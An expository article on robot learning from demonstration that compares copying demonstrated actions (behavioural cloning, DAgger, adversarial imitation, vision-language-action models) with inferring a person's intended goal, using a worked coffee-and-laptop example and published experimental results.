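# Learning Human Preferences from Demonstrations: Copying Actions or Inferring the Intended Outcome

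## What a demonstration shows, and three things a robot could take from it

In learning from demonstration, a branch of robotics, a person teaches a robot a task by performing it rather than programming it. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) recommends this approach when the ideal behaviour can be demonstrated but not easily scripted or scored. The practice began in factories. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes systems of the 1980s in which an operator steered a robot arm through a job while the machine stored positions and forces, which software then divided into key points for the robot to reproduce. Later researchers wanted robots that could learn from several performances and then cope with a new situation. Such a robot has to change some part of the demonstration to fit,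 which pure playback never required, and nothing in the recording marks which part the person cared about.

In a small example, a person carries a full cup of coffee from a counter to a desk, and a robot has a recording of the whole trip. Seen from above, the room can be drawn as a grid of squares, with the desk four squares along from the counter and an open laptop on the straight line between them. The direct route takes four steps and passes the cup over the laptop. The person instead steps one square to the side, goes four squares along and steps back in, taking six steps and spilling nothing.

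The robot could keep the six moves, the end state (a cup of coffee on the desk), or a ranking of whole trajectories in which going round the laptop ranks above going over it, even though both routes deliver the coffee. The table shows what the robot does next time in each case, assuming the learned ranking is "keep the cup away from laptops, and otherwise take the short way".

| What the robot learned | Same room | Laptop gone | Desk one square further off, laptop still there |
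|---|---|---|---|
| The actions | Six steps, round the laptop | Six steps, round nothing | Six steps, and it lets go of the cup one square short of the desk |
| The end state | Four steps, over the laptop | Four steps | Five steps, over the laptop |
| A ranking of trajectories | Six steps, round the laptop | Four steps | Seven steps, round the laptop |

The bottom row looks best only because the example supplies the right ranking. If the person went round because they like to walk past the window, the robot that repeats the six steps in the laptop-free room does what they wanted. If they were half asleep and would have been happy with the short route, the robot that learned only the end state has it right. The recording is identical in all of these cases.

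### The same choice in symbols

A *state*, s, is everything the robot keeps track of at one moment, which here means the positions of the cup, the laptop and the desk. An *action*, a, is one move. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, where T is the number of steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are policies. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) count them among the systems that learn to map sensor input directly to action.

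To say that one policy is better than another, a designer needs a score. The standard framework is the *Markov decision process*, which Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020), in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, use for robots that handle objects. It has five parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
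- a *reward* function R(s, a, s′), a number for each such step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The robot aims to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … In the coffee example, suppose each step has a reward of −1, passing over the laptop adds a further −p, and γ is 1. The direct route has a return of −4 − p and the detour has −6, so the detour has the higher return whenever p is greater than 2.

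Kroemer and his co-authors group similar tasks, such as opening different doors, into a *task family*. They write the reward for task i as R_i = G_i − C, where G_i is the goal of that task and C is a background cost shared by the whole family. The three rooms in the table form a small task family. If the laptop penalty is part of C, it applies in every room, but a robot that learned only G_i has no reason to go around the laptop.

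With this notation, the three things the robot might take from the demonstration are three different mathematical objects:

- π(a | s), a policy: the probability of each action in each state.
- U(s_T), an *outcome preference*: a score for the end state alone, indifferent to how the robot got there.
- U(s₀, a₀, …, s_T), a *path preference*: a score for the whole trajectory, which can differ between two trajectories that finish in the same state.

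An outcome preference is a special case of a path preference that depends only on the last state. A sum of step-by-step rewards is also a special case, since each reward (a *Markov reward*) depends only on the current state, action and next state. A policy, by contrast, tells the robot what to do in each state but not what those actions are meant to achieve.

The line between outcome and path is less firm than the notation suggests, because it depends on what the state includes and what might go wrong. If cups never spill, both routes end in exactly the same state, so the only reason to take the detour is a preference for that path. But if there is a small chance of a spill, the detour makes it more likely that the coffee reaches the desk and the laptop stays dry. That is an end state, so someone who cares only about outcomes would still take the detour. Much of what looks like fussiness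 about method may be worry about outcomes that happened not to occur during the demonstration.

### People who do not always take the best route

The half-asleep demonstrator is a real difficulty for any method that reasons backwards from behaviour to preference. If the robot assumes that people always choose the best option, one careless detour proves that the short route was worse. Researchers usually assume something softer, called *Boltzmann-rational* choice after a formula from statistical physics. The person picks each trajectory τ with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

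P(τ) = exp(β U(τ)) / Σ exp(β U(τ′))

The sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ the person could have chosen. The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best trajectory.

Suppose that the two coffee routes are the only options and that β is 1. If the laptop penalty p is 5, the detour is better by 3 and the person takes it about 95% of the time. If p is 0, the detour is worse by 2 and they take it about 12% of the time. A single detour is therefore about eight times as likely from a person who cares about the laptop as from one who doesn't, which is decent evidence but well short of proof. For a very erratic person, with β at 0.1, the ratio drops to about 1.3, which is hardly evidence. So how much the robot can learn from one detour depends heavily on the β it assumes, and it can't check that assumption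 from one detour.

### How the demonstration reaches the robot

There are three common ways to record a demonstration, and Ravichandar and colleagues describe the strengths and drawbacks of each. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the person moves the robot's arm through the task while the robot's own sensors record. This takes little training and works well for arms, but less well for legged robots or many-fingered hands, and the data often need smoothing. In *teleoperation*, the person controls the robot with a joystick, virtual-reality headset or similar device. This suits more complicated machines and lets the teacher be elsewhere, but somebody has to build the interface and the teacher may need practice. In *passive observation*, the person does the task with their own body while the robot watches, often on video, which is the easiest method for the person but the hardest for the robot.

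It is hard because the robot has to map what a human body did onto what its own body can do, which is called the *correspondence problem*. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) points out that grippers apply force differently from hands, and cameras pick up changes differently from eyes. The person in the example may hook two fingers through the cup's handle and keep it level with small turns of the wrist. A robot with a two-pronged claw and a stiff wrist has no equivalent movement. Guiding the robot's arm by hand largely removes this problem, because the robot can make every movement that is recorded.

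Chernova and Thomaz mention another important mismatch, in which the teacher may act on something that the robot's sensors don't capture. If the laptop is outside the camera's view, no inference method can recover the reason for the detour. Some researchers have dealt with this by having the teacher steer the robot while looking only at the robot's camera feed.

The recording method also limits what a robot can learn from a demonstration. Some systems that Chernova and Thomaz describe store only the sequence of states, not the actions. Others track the objects and ignore the teacher's movements. A robot that has only the path of a cup can still learn where the cup should end up or which way it should travel, but it cannot copy the teacher's arm movements.

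The general theory comes from Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Hertfordshire, who began work on it in 1998. *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* defines a correspondence between two bodies as a pairing of their states and a pairing of their action sequences, such that corresponding actions taken from corresponding states lead to corresponding states. The pairing can be partial, and it need not be obvious. For example, dolphins that imitate human trainers use their tails where the trainers use their legs. To copy a behaviour, the imitator divides it into k segments and looks for actions of its own that minimise the total mismatch, with an error measure d giving the mismatch for each segment.

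What counts as a good match then depends on d and k. If d ignores states, only the actions count, which researchers in animal behaviour call mimicry. If d ignores actions, only the states along the way count, or only the end result if k is also 1. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, working with Aris Alissandrakis, tried this out with chess pieces as the bodies. A knight cannot make the moves in a queen's three-move zigzag, but it can aim for the queen's final square or roughly follow the queen's path, and its behaviour looks very different depending on which the measure rewards. The theory gives no way to choose the measure. In their view, how good a match is depends on the viewpoint of some observer.

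### What to imitate and how to imitate

Roboticists came to treat *how to imitate* and *what to imitate* as separate problems. The first is the correspondence problem, and the second is deciding which features of the demonstration matter. In their 2008 chapter, Billard and Calinon also list "when" and "who" to imitate, and acknowledge that hardly anyone had worked on them.

*Discovering optimal imitation strategies* (Billard, Epars and colleagues, 2004) was an early attempt to have a robot work out for itself what to copy. It distinguished four levels of copying: the goal only (move the same box), the path of the box, the relation between hand and box (always use the left hand, say), and the exact gesture. A demonstrator moved coloured boxes around a table and repeated each task five times, keeping one feature fixed. The software counted how often each feature recurred, took the most regular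 one as the point of the demonstration, and had the robot reproduce only that. In simulation, the software told all the strategies apart.

This approach assumes that whatever stays the same across demonstrations is what matters. That works when the teacher deliberately varies everything else, but it fails in the coffee example because five demonstrations in the same room would all repeat both the detour and the destination.

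A year later Calinon, Guenter and Billard, in *Goal-Directed Imitation in a Humanoid Robot*, met this difficulty in practice. They borrowed an experiment from developmental psychology in which an adult reaches across their body to touch a dot on a table. Children who copy the adult tend to touch the right dot but with the nearer hand, which gets the gesture wrong. Without the dots, they make this substitution much less often. In the robot version, the demonstrator performed each movement five times, so consistently that the software gave every feature a high weight, between 0.73 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the robot's arm was too short to reach across and touch the dot, so it could either copy the gesture or reach the target, and the statistics gave no way to rank the two.

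So the experimenters set the priorities by hand. With equal priorities, copying the gesture had a lower cost than using the nearer arm (0.16 against 0.36), and the robot reached across and missed the dot. When they gave most of the weight to the distance between hand and dot, using the nearer arm had the lower cost (0.08 against 0.22). With the same weighting but no dots on the table, the robot went back to copying the gesture, much as the children did. Calinon and colleagues concluded that a robot can hardly learn such priorities by watching alone, and that it needs feedback or explicit teaching. The result comes from one simple reaching task, but the reasoning does not depend on the task. If two features always occur together in the data, counting how often each occurs cannot show which one the person would give up.

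*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) returns to this question with current models. It tests whether they can watch a video of a person doing a job and then do the same job at four levels of difference from the video, starting with no difference. If nothing has changed, the robot should match the motion. If the objects have moved, it should reach the same final arrangement by a different trajectory. If the objects are of the same kind but look different, it should do the same task, and if they work differently (matcha powder in place of a tea bag), it should serve the same purpose. Nobody tells the robot which situation it is in, so it has to work out how much of the demonstration still applies. The nine models performed about equally well on the first three levels and far worse on the fourth.

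This benchmark's main automatic score measures whether the goal conditions hold at the end of the episode. A robot that carried the coffee over the laptop would pass on that score, but the human judges, who watch the robot alongside the original video, might well mark it down.

### Five answers

Researchers have defended five views of what the robot should do. It could copy the demonstrated actions, most simply by *behavioural cloning*, which means training a policy to predict what the person did in each state. It could infer the end state the person wanted and find its own way there. It could infer a reward over the whole course of action by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstration optimal or nearly so. It could infer rules about the required order of steps, what the person permits and what to avoid. Or it could leave the question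 open for now and ask the person.

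## The case for copying the demonstrated actions

A person carrying coffee to a desk keeps the cup level, slows down near the edge and turns the handle towards whoever will drink from it. If asked afterwards what they wanted, they would probably say "coffee on the desk" and not think to mention the rest. A robot working from that answer would lose these details, but one that copies the movements keeps most of them without anyone having to work out which ones matter.

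Copying also doesn't require a theory of the person. The analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) allows the demonstrator to follow any policy, good or bad, so there is no β to guess. Copying doesn't require a model of the world either. A robot that knows only the goal has to plan its own way there, which means predicting how liquid, cloth or a half-open drawer will respond when pushed, while a copier only has to predict what the person would do next.

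The alternatives to copying have their own problems. Gammelli and colleagues warn that robots can exploit a badly written reward function in unwanted ways, and that learning by trial and error can be expensive or unsafe. A robot could instead learn the reward from demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, question the need for this, since often the aim is only to act as the expert does. Learning a reward first can take a lot of computation, and the robot must still work out how to act afterwards. Some researchers add that copying is safer because the robot stays close to what people already do.

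### Behavioural cloning

The data are state-action pairs (s_i, a_i), one for each recorded moment, and the coffee trip gives six of them. A real robot would record several pairs a second, with camera images and joint positions representing the state and a motor command as the action.

The designer then chooses a policy π_θ, usually a neural network, where θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, and a loss that measures how badly the policy predicts the person. A common choice is

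L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a_i | s_i)

where N is the number of pairs. The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to what the person actually did. Training adjusts θ to bring the loss down. When Ho and Ermon trained cloned policies for comparison with their own method, they held back 30% of the pairs and stopped once the error on those pairs no longer fell, which guards against memorising the rest.

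To carry out the task, the robot observes the state, takes an action from the policy and repeats. It never uses a reward, a goal or a plan, and it can finish training without moving.

The choice of loss can matter a lot when demonstrators act differently. Suppose half of them veer left around the laptop and half veer right. If the network outputs a single movement and is trained to minimize the squared distance from the demonstrated one, its best prediction is the average of the two, which is straight ahead and over the laptop. To copy people who differ, a policy has to represent several good options without averaging them.

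### How vision-language-action models scale this up

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a very large policy trained mainly in this way. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers take a network already trained on images and text from the internet and train it further by imitation on large collections of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. The network takes in the instruction, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions, rather than a single action.

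Many current VLAs produce the chunk by *flow matching*. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) credits π0, a model by Black and colleagues, with introducing a flow-matching component for this purpose. In the common version, each training step takes a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of pure random noise z, and mixes them:

x_u = (1 − u)z + uA

Here u runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the real actions). The network sees the mixture x_u, the value of u and the robot's observation o, and it learns to predict the direction from noise to actions by minimising

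‖v_θ(x_u, u, o) − (A − z)‖²

To act, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until the noise becomes a chunk of actions. Different noise can lead to different chunks, so the robot can go left one time and right another instead of averaging the two. Diffusion heads, which robot researchers widely adopted after a 2023 system called Diffusion Policy, work similarly by removing noise in stages.

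Generating actions from noise in many small steps slows the robot's reactions. The 2026 paper on Δ flow matching proposes starting instead from the actions the robot has just carried out, which should already resemble the next ones. π0.5, the successor to π0, trains on a more varied mixture of data so that it can cope with unfamiliar places.

Some evidence suggests that scale helps cloned policies retain what they have learned. The paper on forgetting trained models on ten simulated tasks in sequence, replaying a fifth of the data from each earlier task. Across four sets of tasks, π0 averaged 77% success and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 averaged 92%, against 51% to 70% for three small cloned policies trained from scratch. The small policies lost between 13 and 25 percentage points on old tasks as they learned new ones, while GR00T lost about 3 and π0 improved slightly.

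Copying seems to benefit a good deal from knowledge that has nothing to do with robots. On three of those sets, a version of π0 with no earlier training averaged 66% success. Starting from the image-and-text network raised this to 90%. Adding the large robot datasets gave 86%, so they did not raise success in this test, but they did reduce forgetting when the models had only ten stored samples per task to rehearse.

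### Why small errors compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples a network meets in use resemble its training data. Robots break this assumption because each action affects what the robot sees next. Dean Pomerleau ran into the problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. The human driver never strayed far from the middle of the road, so the network had no examples of how to get back there.

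Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the gap between the robot's performance and the demonstrator's can grow with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation. Let ε be the chance that the robot picks a wrong action at each step while it is still in familiar states, and let T be the number of steps. Suppose the worst case, in which after its first mistake the robot gets every remaining step wrong.

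The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), since the robot must get the first t − 1 steps right and then slip. It then loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected number of lost steps is therefore

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), for t from 1 to T

When εT is small, the factor (1 − ε)^(t−1) is close to 1, and the sum is roughly ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2. There are T chances to slip, and each slip loses about T/2 steps on average.

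If a robot errs once in a thousand decisions and its errors are independent and don't affect later steps, it will get an average of 0.1 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If an error instead ruins that step and every later one, the formula gives an average of 4.9 lost steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. In a 1,000-step task, the robot loses about 368 steps.

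In the general form of the result, J(π) is the total cost of running policy π, with the cost of each step between 0 and 1, and π* is the expert's policy. A cloned policy with error rate ε on the expert's own states satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) finds the same quadratic dependence when a discount factor γ replaces the fixed horizon, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

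These are worst cases, and in many tasks small errors do less harm. If the cup drifts a centimetre to one side, the next action may bring it back. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, cloning did very well on a simulated reaching task and needed fewer demonstrations than their own method. Action chunks may also help, because a robot that commits to ten actions at a time makes a tenth as many decisions, but it also acts for longer without responding to what it sees.

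### Corrections in the states the robot reaches

If the trouble is that the demonstrations never cover the robot's own mistakes, the obvious remedy is to collect some that do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
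2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to the data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate that a policy can achieve on the states the robot visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If nobody can correct it, as when the robot spills coffee on a keyboard, u can be as large as T and this advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the T² growth without extra assumptions, even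 if it can query the expert as it learns. DAgger's result is consistent with that proof because it assumes that mistakes are recoverable.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a human expert supplied the correct steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well in advance and the data had no examples of what to do right next to one. Once DAgger had added those situations to the data, its policy learned to get him unstuck.

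The burden falls mostly on the expert. Fifteen laps came to about 15,000 labels, or 50 minutes of steering at five decisions a second. In the Mario experiment the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which could label 5,000 moments a round without fatigue. A person has to judge the right action either live, while the robot does something else, or afterwards from a recording, and neither feels much like doing the task. The robot also has to reach the bad states before anyone can correct it. In a game the kart reappears on the track, but a robot carrying coffee may have to spill some. Gammelli and colleagues describe a less demanding variant in which the robot requests help only when its confidence is low, which depends on its confidence estimates being accurate.

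### Matching where the person goes as well as what they do

Generative adversarial imitation learning, the method that Ho and Ermon proposed, attacks the same problem without further help from the expert. It aims to match the person's *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

When the robot drifts somewhere the demonstrations don't cover, it now has a mismatch to correct. To find the mismatch, the method trains a second network, the *discriminator* D, to tell the robot's state-action pairs from the person's. D(s, a) is near 1 for pairs that look like the robot's and near 0 for pairs that look like the person's. The robot practises to reduce log D(s, a), the discriminator trains again on the robot's new behaviour, and the two steps repeat.

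Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control problems, using experts trained on known cost functions. Their method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest problem, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert at every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. But their method needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost function, which is tolerable in a simulator but much less so with a real robot arm.

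The method is a middle ground between copying actions and inferring a reward. Ho and Ermon proved that if inverse reinforcement learning can choose any reward, with no penalty for complicated ones, then training a robot on the result reproduces the expert's occupancy measure. Their method therefore matches the occupancy measure directly, but it doesn't produce a reward that someone could use elsewhere. The discriminator's score describes how the robot currently differs from the expert. If the copying succeeds perfectly, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so moving over the laptop gets the same score as moving around it.

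Some versions drop the actions and match only states, which suits a robot learning from video. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, cautions that matching how often each state occurs does not necessarily produce the expert's behaviour. Matching the transitions from one state to the next is stricter, but it assumes the robot's body can make the same transitions, which brings back the correspondence problem.

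### What a policy leaves out

None of these methods represents why the person took an action. The same actions produce the same cloned policy whether the person was protecting the laptop, enjoying the window or barely paying attention. DAgger adds state-action pairs from new states, and these may well contain clues to the reason, such as the person snatching the cup back whenever it nears the keyboard. But the policy is still trained only to predict those actions.

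A policy that takes a goal as an extra input still largely copies the demonstrated actions. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods that label each trajectory with an outcome ω, such as the state it ended in, and train π(a | s, ω) to predict the trajectory's actions. The written instruction to a VLA plays a similar role. A robot told "cup on the desk" does what people did on trips that ended with a cup on the desk, including any detour they took.

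A defender of copying can reply that, with varied enough data, a policy doesn't need to know why people take a detour. If the data cover thousands of rooms, and people go round only when there is a laptop, a good policy will learn to do the same and will look as if it understood. This is a fair reply where the data vary in the right way, though a network may instead respond to something that tends to accompany laptops, such as a desk lamp. But the only way round might be thirty steps long, a choice no demonstrator faced. The right action then depends on how the person ranks the two routes, and the policy was trained only to copy the next action.

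## The case for inferring the end state the person wanted

The coffee trip took six steps because of where the laptop and desk were, and because the person had legs and hands. On the goal-based view, those steps were only a means of getting the coffee to the desk. If the desk moves or the robot has wheels, the steps may be useless, but the goal is still to have coffee on the desk. The robot should therefore infer the end state and plan its own way there.

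To infer the goal, the robot needs a world model, which copying does not require, and it has to work from a recording that shows only movements. Most research on this problem assumes that people tend to act fairly efficiently to get what they want, so their movements are evidence of their goal.

### Bayes' rule over goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a calculation, which they offered as a theory of how people understand each other:

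1. List the possible goals and give each a prior probability, P(g).
2. For each goal, work out the cheapest way to reach it from every state. In their mazes a straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2 and standing still costs 1, until the goal is reached and the costs stop.
3. Turn these costs into action probabilities. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q_g(s, a)), where Q_g(s, a) is minus the expected cost of taking that action and then carrying on to g. As before, β sets how reliable the person is.
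4. Multiply together the probabilities of the observed actions and apply Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | g, environment) P(g | environment)

Suppose someone is walking towards a wall with two equally likely destinations behind it, A and B. They can go round the end of the wall or through a gap in the middle. The route to A is 9 units long round the end and 10 through the gap, while the route to B is 11 round the end and 8 through the gap. With β at 1, a person heading for A goes round the end about 73% of the time, and a person heading for B does so about 5% of the time. If they go round, the probability of A rises from 50% to 94%. Going round is evidence for A only because the person could have used the gap. If the gap were bricked up, everybody would have to go round, and the same walk would leave the probability at 50%.

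Baker and her co-authors' mazes tested whether people reason like this.

Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though the dot's latest moves fitted both. The best version of the model, in which the goal can change along the way, had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings.

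A version with one fixed goal, which is what a simple robot would probably use, reached a correlation of only 0.82 with participants' judgments. In a second experiment, participants looked back and judged what the dot had been aiming for earlier, and the fixed-goal version fell to 0.57. A crude rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, scored 0.96 and 0.91 in the two experiments, so most of the animations evidently didn't require much planning theory. The rule failed mainly where the latest moves were ambiguous and only the earlier route revealed the goal. Because the experimenters scripted the dot's paths, the correlations measure how well the model matches human observers, and are little evidence of how often the model or the observers would be right about a real person.

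The fixed-goal version can also explain a detour only by treating the person as unreliable. Baker and colleagues tried another version that allows for an errand on the way. Neither version would identify that someone was keeping coffee away from a laptop unless the designer had already included the laptop in the costs.

### Finishing what the teacher started

Once a robot has inferred a person's probable goal, it can use that goal to choose its own actions in situations the demonstration never covered. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, similarly used inferred goals to predict what someone would do after the environment changed.

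Verma and Rao, in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, built an imitator that infers its teacher's goal in a simulated 7-by-7 maze. It first explored the maze, counting the outcomes of each action, and learned a policy for reaching each goal. It then received noisy observations of a teacher who was heading for one of three goals but took a detour and stopped before arriving. The imitator picked the most probable goal and went there without the detour, much as toddlers will complete an action that an adult has tried and failed to do.

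The imitator doesn't have to wait until it is sure. While several goals are still possible, it can weight the policy for each one by that goal's current probability:

P(a | o) = Σ P(a | g, o) P(g | o)

Here o is everything the imitator has observed so far, and the sum runs over the goals. In a second test, the imitator moved at the same time as the teacher. When the teacher was out of sight, it kept heading for the likely goals, and it caught up afterwards. Verma and Rao acknowledged that a humanoid robot, with its many joints, would probably need an extremely large number of trials to learn such a model.

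### Was the cracker box part of the goal?

In a kitchen, unlike in a maze with three marked goals, a demonstration ends with many objects in particular positions, and the person cared where only a few of them ended up. Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, give the example of a person who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have moved it only because it was in the way of the bowl. A robot that guesses wrong will either fail to store the crackers or move them unnecessarily.

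Their program writes a goal as a list of facts that should be true, such as "cracker box in storage", chosen from a fixed vocabulary. It tracks the objects in a video and cuts the video into segments, each with one moving object. The movement may make a new fact true, clear a path for an object that moves later, or both. If it does only one, the program treats that as the movement's purpose. If it does both, the program determines which purpose the movement served more efficiently.

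Let ξ be the path of the box from its starting point s to its final position q, and let g be a possible purpose. The program uses

P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C(ξ) − C*(q→g)) / exp(−C*(s→g))

C(ξ) is the cost of the path the box took. C*(q→g) is the lowest cost of finishing the job from where the box ended up, and C*(s→g) is the lowest cost of doing the whole job from the start. The formula therefore penalises wasted effort. The program multiplies the result by the prior probability of g and chooses the purpose with the higher product. It estimates the lowest costs with a path planner that treats the other objects as obstacles. For instance, to clear the way for the bowl, the planner looks for the shortest move that takes the box out of the region the bowl later passes through.

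Suppose that effort is the distance the box moves, in units of 10 cm, and that the person is equally likely beforehand to want the box in storage or just out of the bowl's way. Moving the box 20 cm would clear the bowl's path, but the person moves it 50 cm, straight to the storage area. This wastes no effort if the goal was storage but 3 units if the goal was to clear the path, which makes the second explanation less likely by a factor of e³, or about 20. Now suppose that storage is 20 cm away but the box blocks the bowl until it has moved 50 cm. If the person moves it 50 cm, the storage explanation has the 3 wasted units, so the same factor favours "out of the way".

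When a movement achieves both of two possible goals, the effort of the person's actual path is the same for each and cancels out of the comparison. The goal that needed the longer movement is then the better explanation, because someone pursuing only the other goal would have stopped sooner. If both goals need about the same movement, comparing effort cannot show which one the person had in mind.

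Finally, the program drops any intended step that only prepares for a later one. If the bowl goes on the stove to cook the food and then returns to the table, "bowl on the stove" is not part of the final goal.

To test this, Huang and colleagues set up a mock kitchen on a table. Each task was to cook tomato soup or spam, with a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box blocking either the pouring or the cooking. In half the tasks, putting the blocking object in a particular place was part of the goal, and in the other half the object was only in the way. People demonstrated each of the 24 tasks four times, giving 96 videos. In the table, precision is the share of the inferred facts that belonged to the true goal, recall is the share of the true goal that the method found, and the last column is the share of demonstrations for which the whole list of inferred facts was exactly right.

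| Method | Precision | Recall | Exact goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final state | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| Every step achieved along the way | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Efficiency, without "out of the way" as a purpose | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Full motion reasoning | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The final state includes nearly everything the person wanted but also much they didn't, so reading the goal from the last frame never gave an exact match. Listing the achieved steps removes much of what the person didn't want but still counts the cracker box as part of the goal every time. Neither the last frame nor the list of actions is enough to identify the goal, because both leave out how far the person had to go for each purpose. Two methods that learned from examples scored no higher than 0.26, though they had fewer than 50 training videos.

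Even the full method got at least one detail wrong in more than half of the goals. This was despite a vocabulary of possible facts that was fixed in advance, and an assumption by Huang and colleagues that the demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear. That assumption is reasonable when someone is teaching a robot, but less so when the robot is just watching someone make dinner.

These scores compare inferred goals with true ones, so they don't measure how often a robot succeeds. Huang and colleagues illustrate the next stage, acting on an inferred goal, with a robot arm in a real kitchen. The person in the video had moved a sugar box to reach the stove. In the robot's kitchen, the box was already out of the way, so the robot left it alone and cooked the spam.

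### When the robot has a different body

That example also transfers from a human body to a robot arm. Hands do not appear in the list of facts, so any robot that uses the same vocabulary can plan from the list.

The difference in bodies still matters when a robot infers the goal, because what counts as efficient depends on who is moving. Verma and Rao's imitator uses its own model of the world in place of the teacher's. Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, likewise propose that a robot use its own experience to recognise what a human intends, as they think children do. This is sensible when the two bodies have similar abilities, but a wheeled robot that judges a person's step over a cable by its own abilities will badly misjudge the effort involved. Huang and colleagues avoid much of the problem by measuring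 how far the object moved and ignoring the arm.

However, different bodies can share more than the end state. A robot with a claw could also take the cup round the laptop, so a difference in bodies is a weak reason to ignore everything that happened before the end state.

In *Do What I Want, Not What I Did*, Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues (2016) used demonstrations to guide how a robot moved when joining two magnetic building pieces. They specified in advance the goal and the available actions, such as approaching, grasping and aligning a piece. The robot learned what each action normally looks like from three demonstrations, for example where the gripper should be relative to the piece. In a new scene, the planner sampled possible movements, discarded any that would cause a collision, and gradually concentrated on those that most resembled the demonstrations. It also looked ahead to avoid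 a grasp that would make the final placement impossible.

In ten simulated trials with new arrangements, a baseline that followed one randomly chosen sequence and planned a single action at a time failed to find a plan seven times. The full planner, which could choose between sequences and look ahead, always found one. A planner that had extra training data but did not look ahead also always found a plan, but it joined the pieces well in only four trials out of ten. Since the experimenters supplied the goal, these results support planning towards a known goal but do not show how well a robot could infer one.

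### People with habits

Goal inference so far assumes that people are efficient apart from random noise, but habits don't fit that assumption. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a person who can reach the grocery shop by two equally short routes and always takes the one through the park, to the north. One morning the person sets off east. A program whose inferences are based only on efficiency would rate the shop and the workplace as equally likely destinations, while anyone who knew the person would say they were going to work.

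Elhadad and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations for each possible goal and train a separate policy on each set, using behavioural cloning or one of two adversarial methods. Given the start of a new trajectory, the program compares the observed actions with what each policy would have done:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

The program chooses the goal with the highest score. It uses copying to recognise goals, and it does no planning when it compares them.

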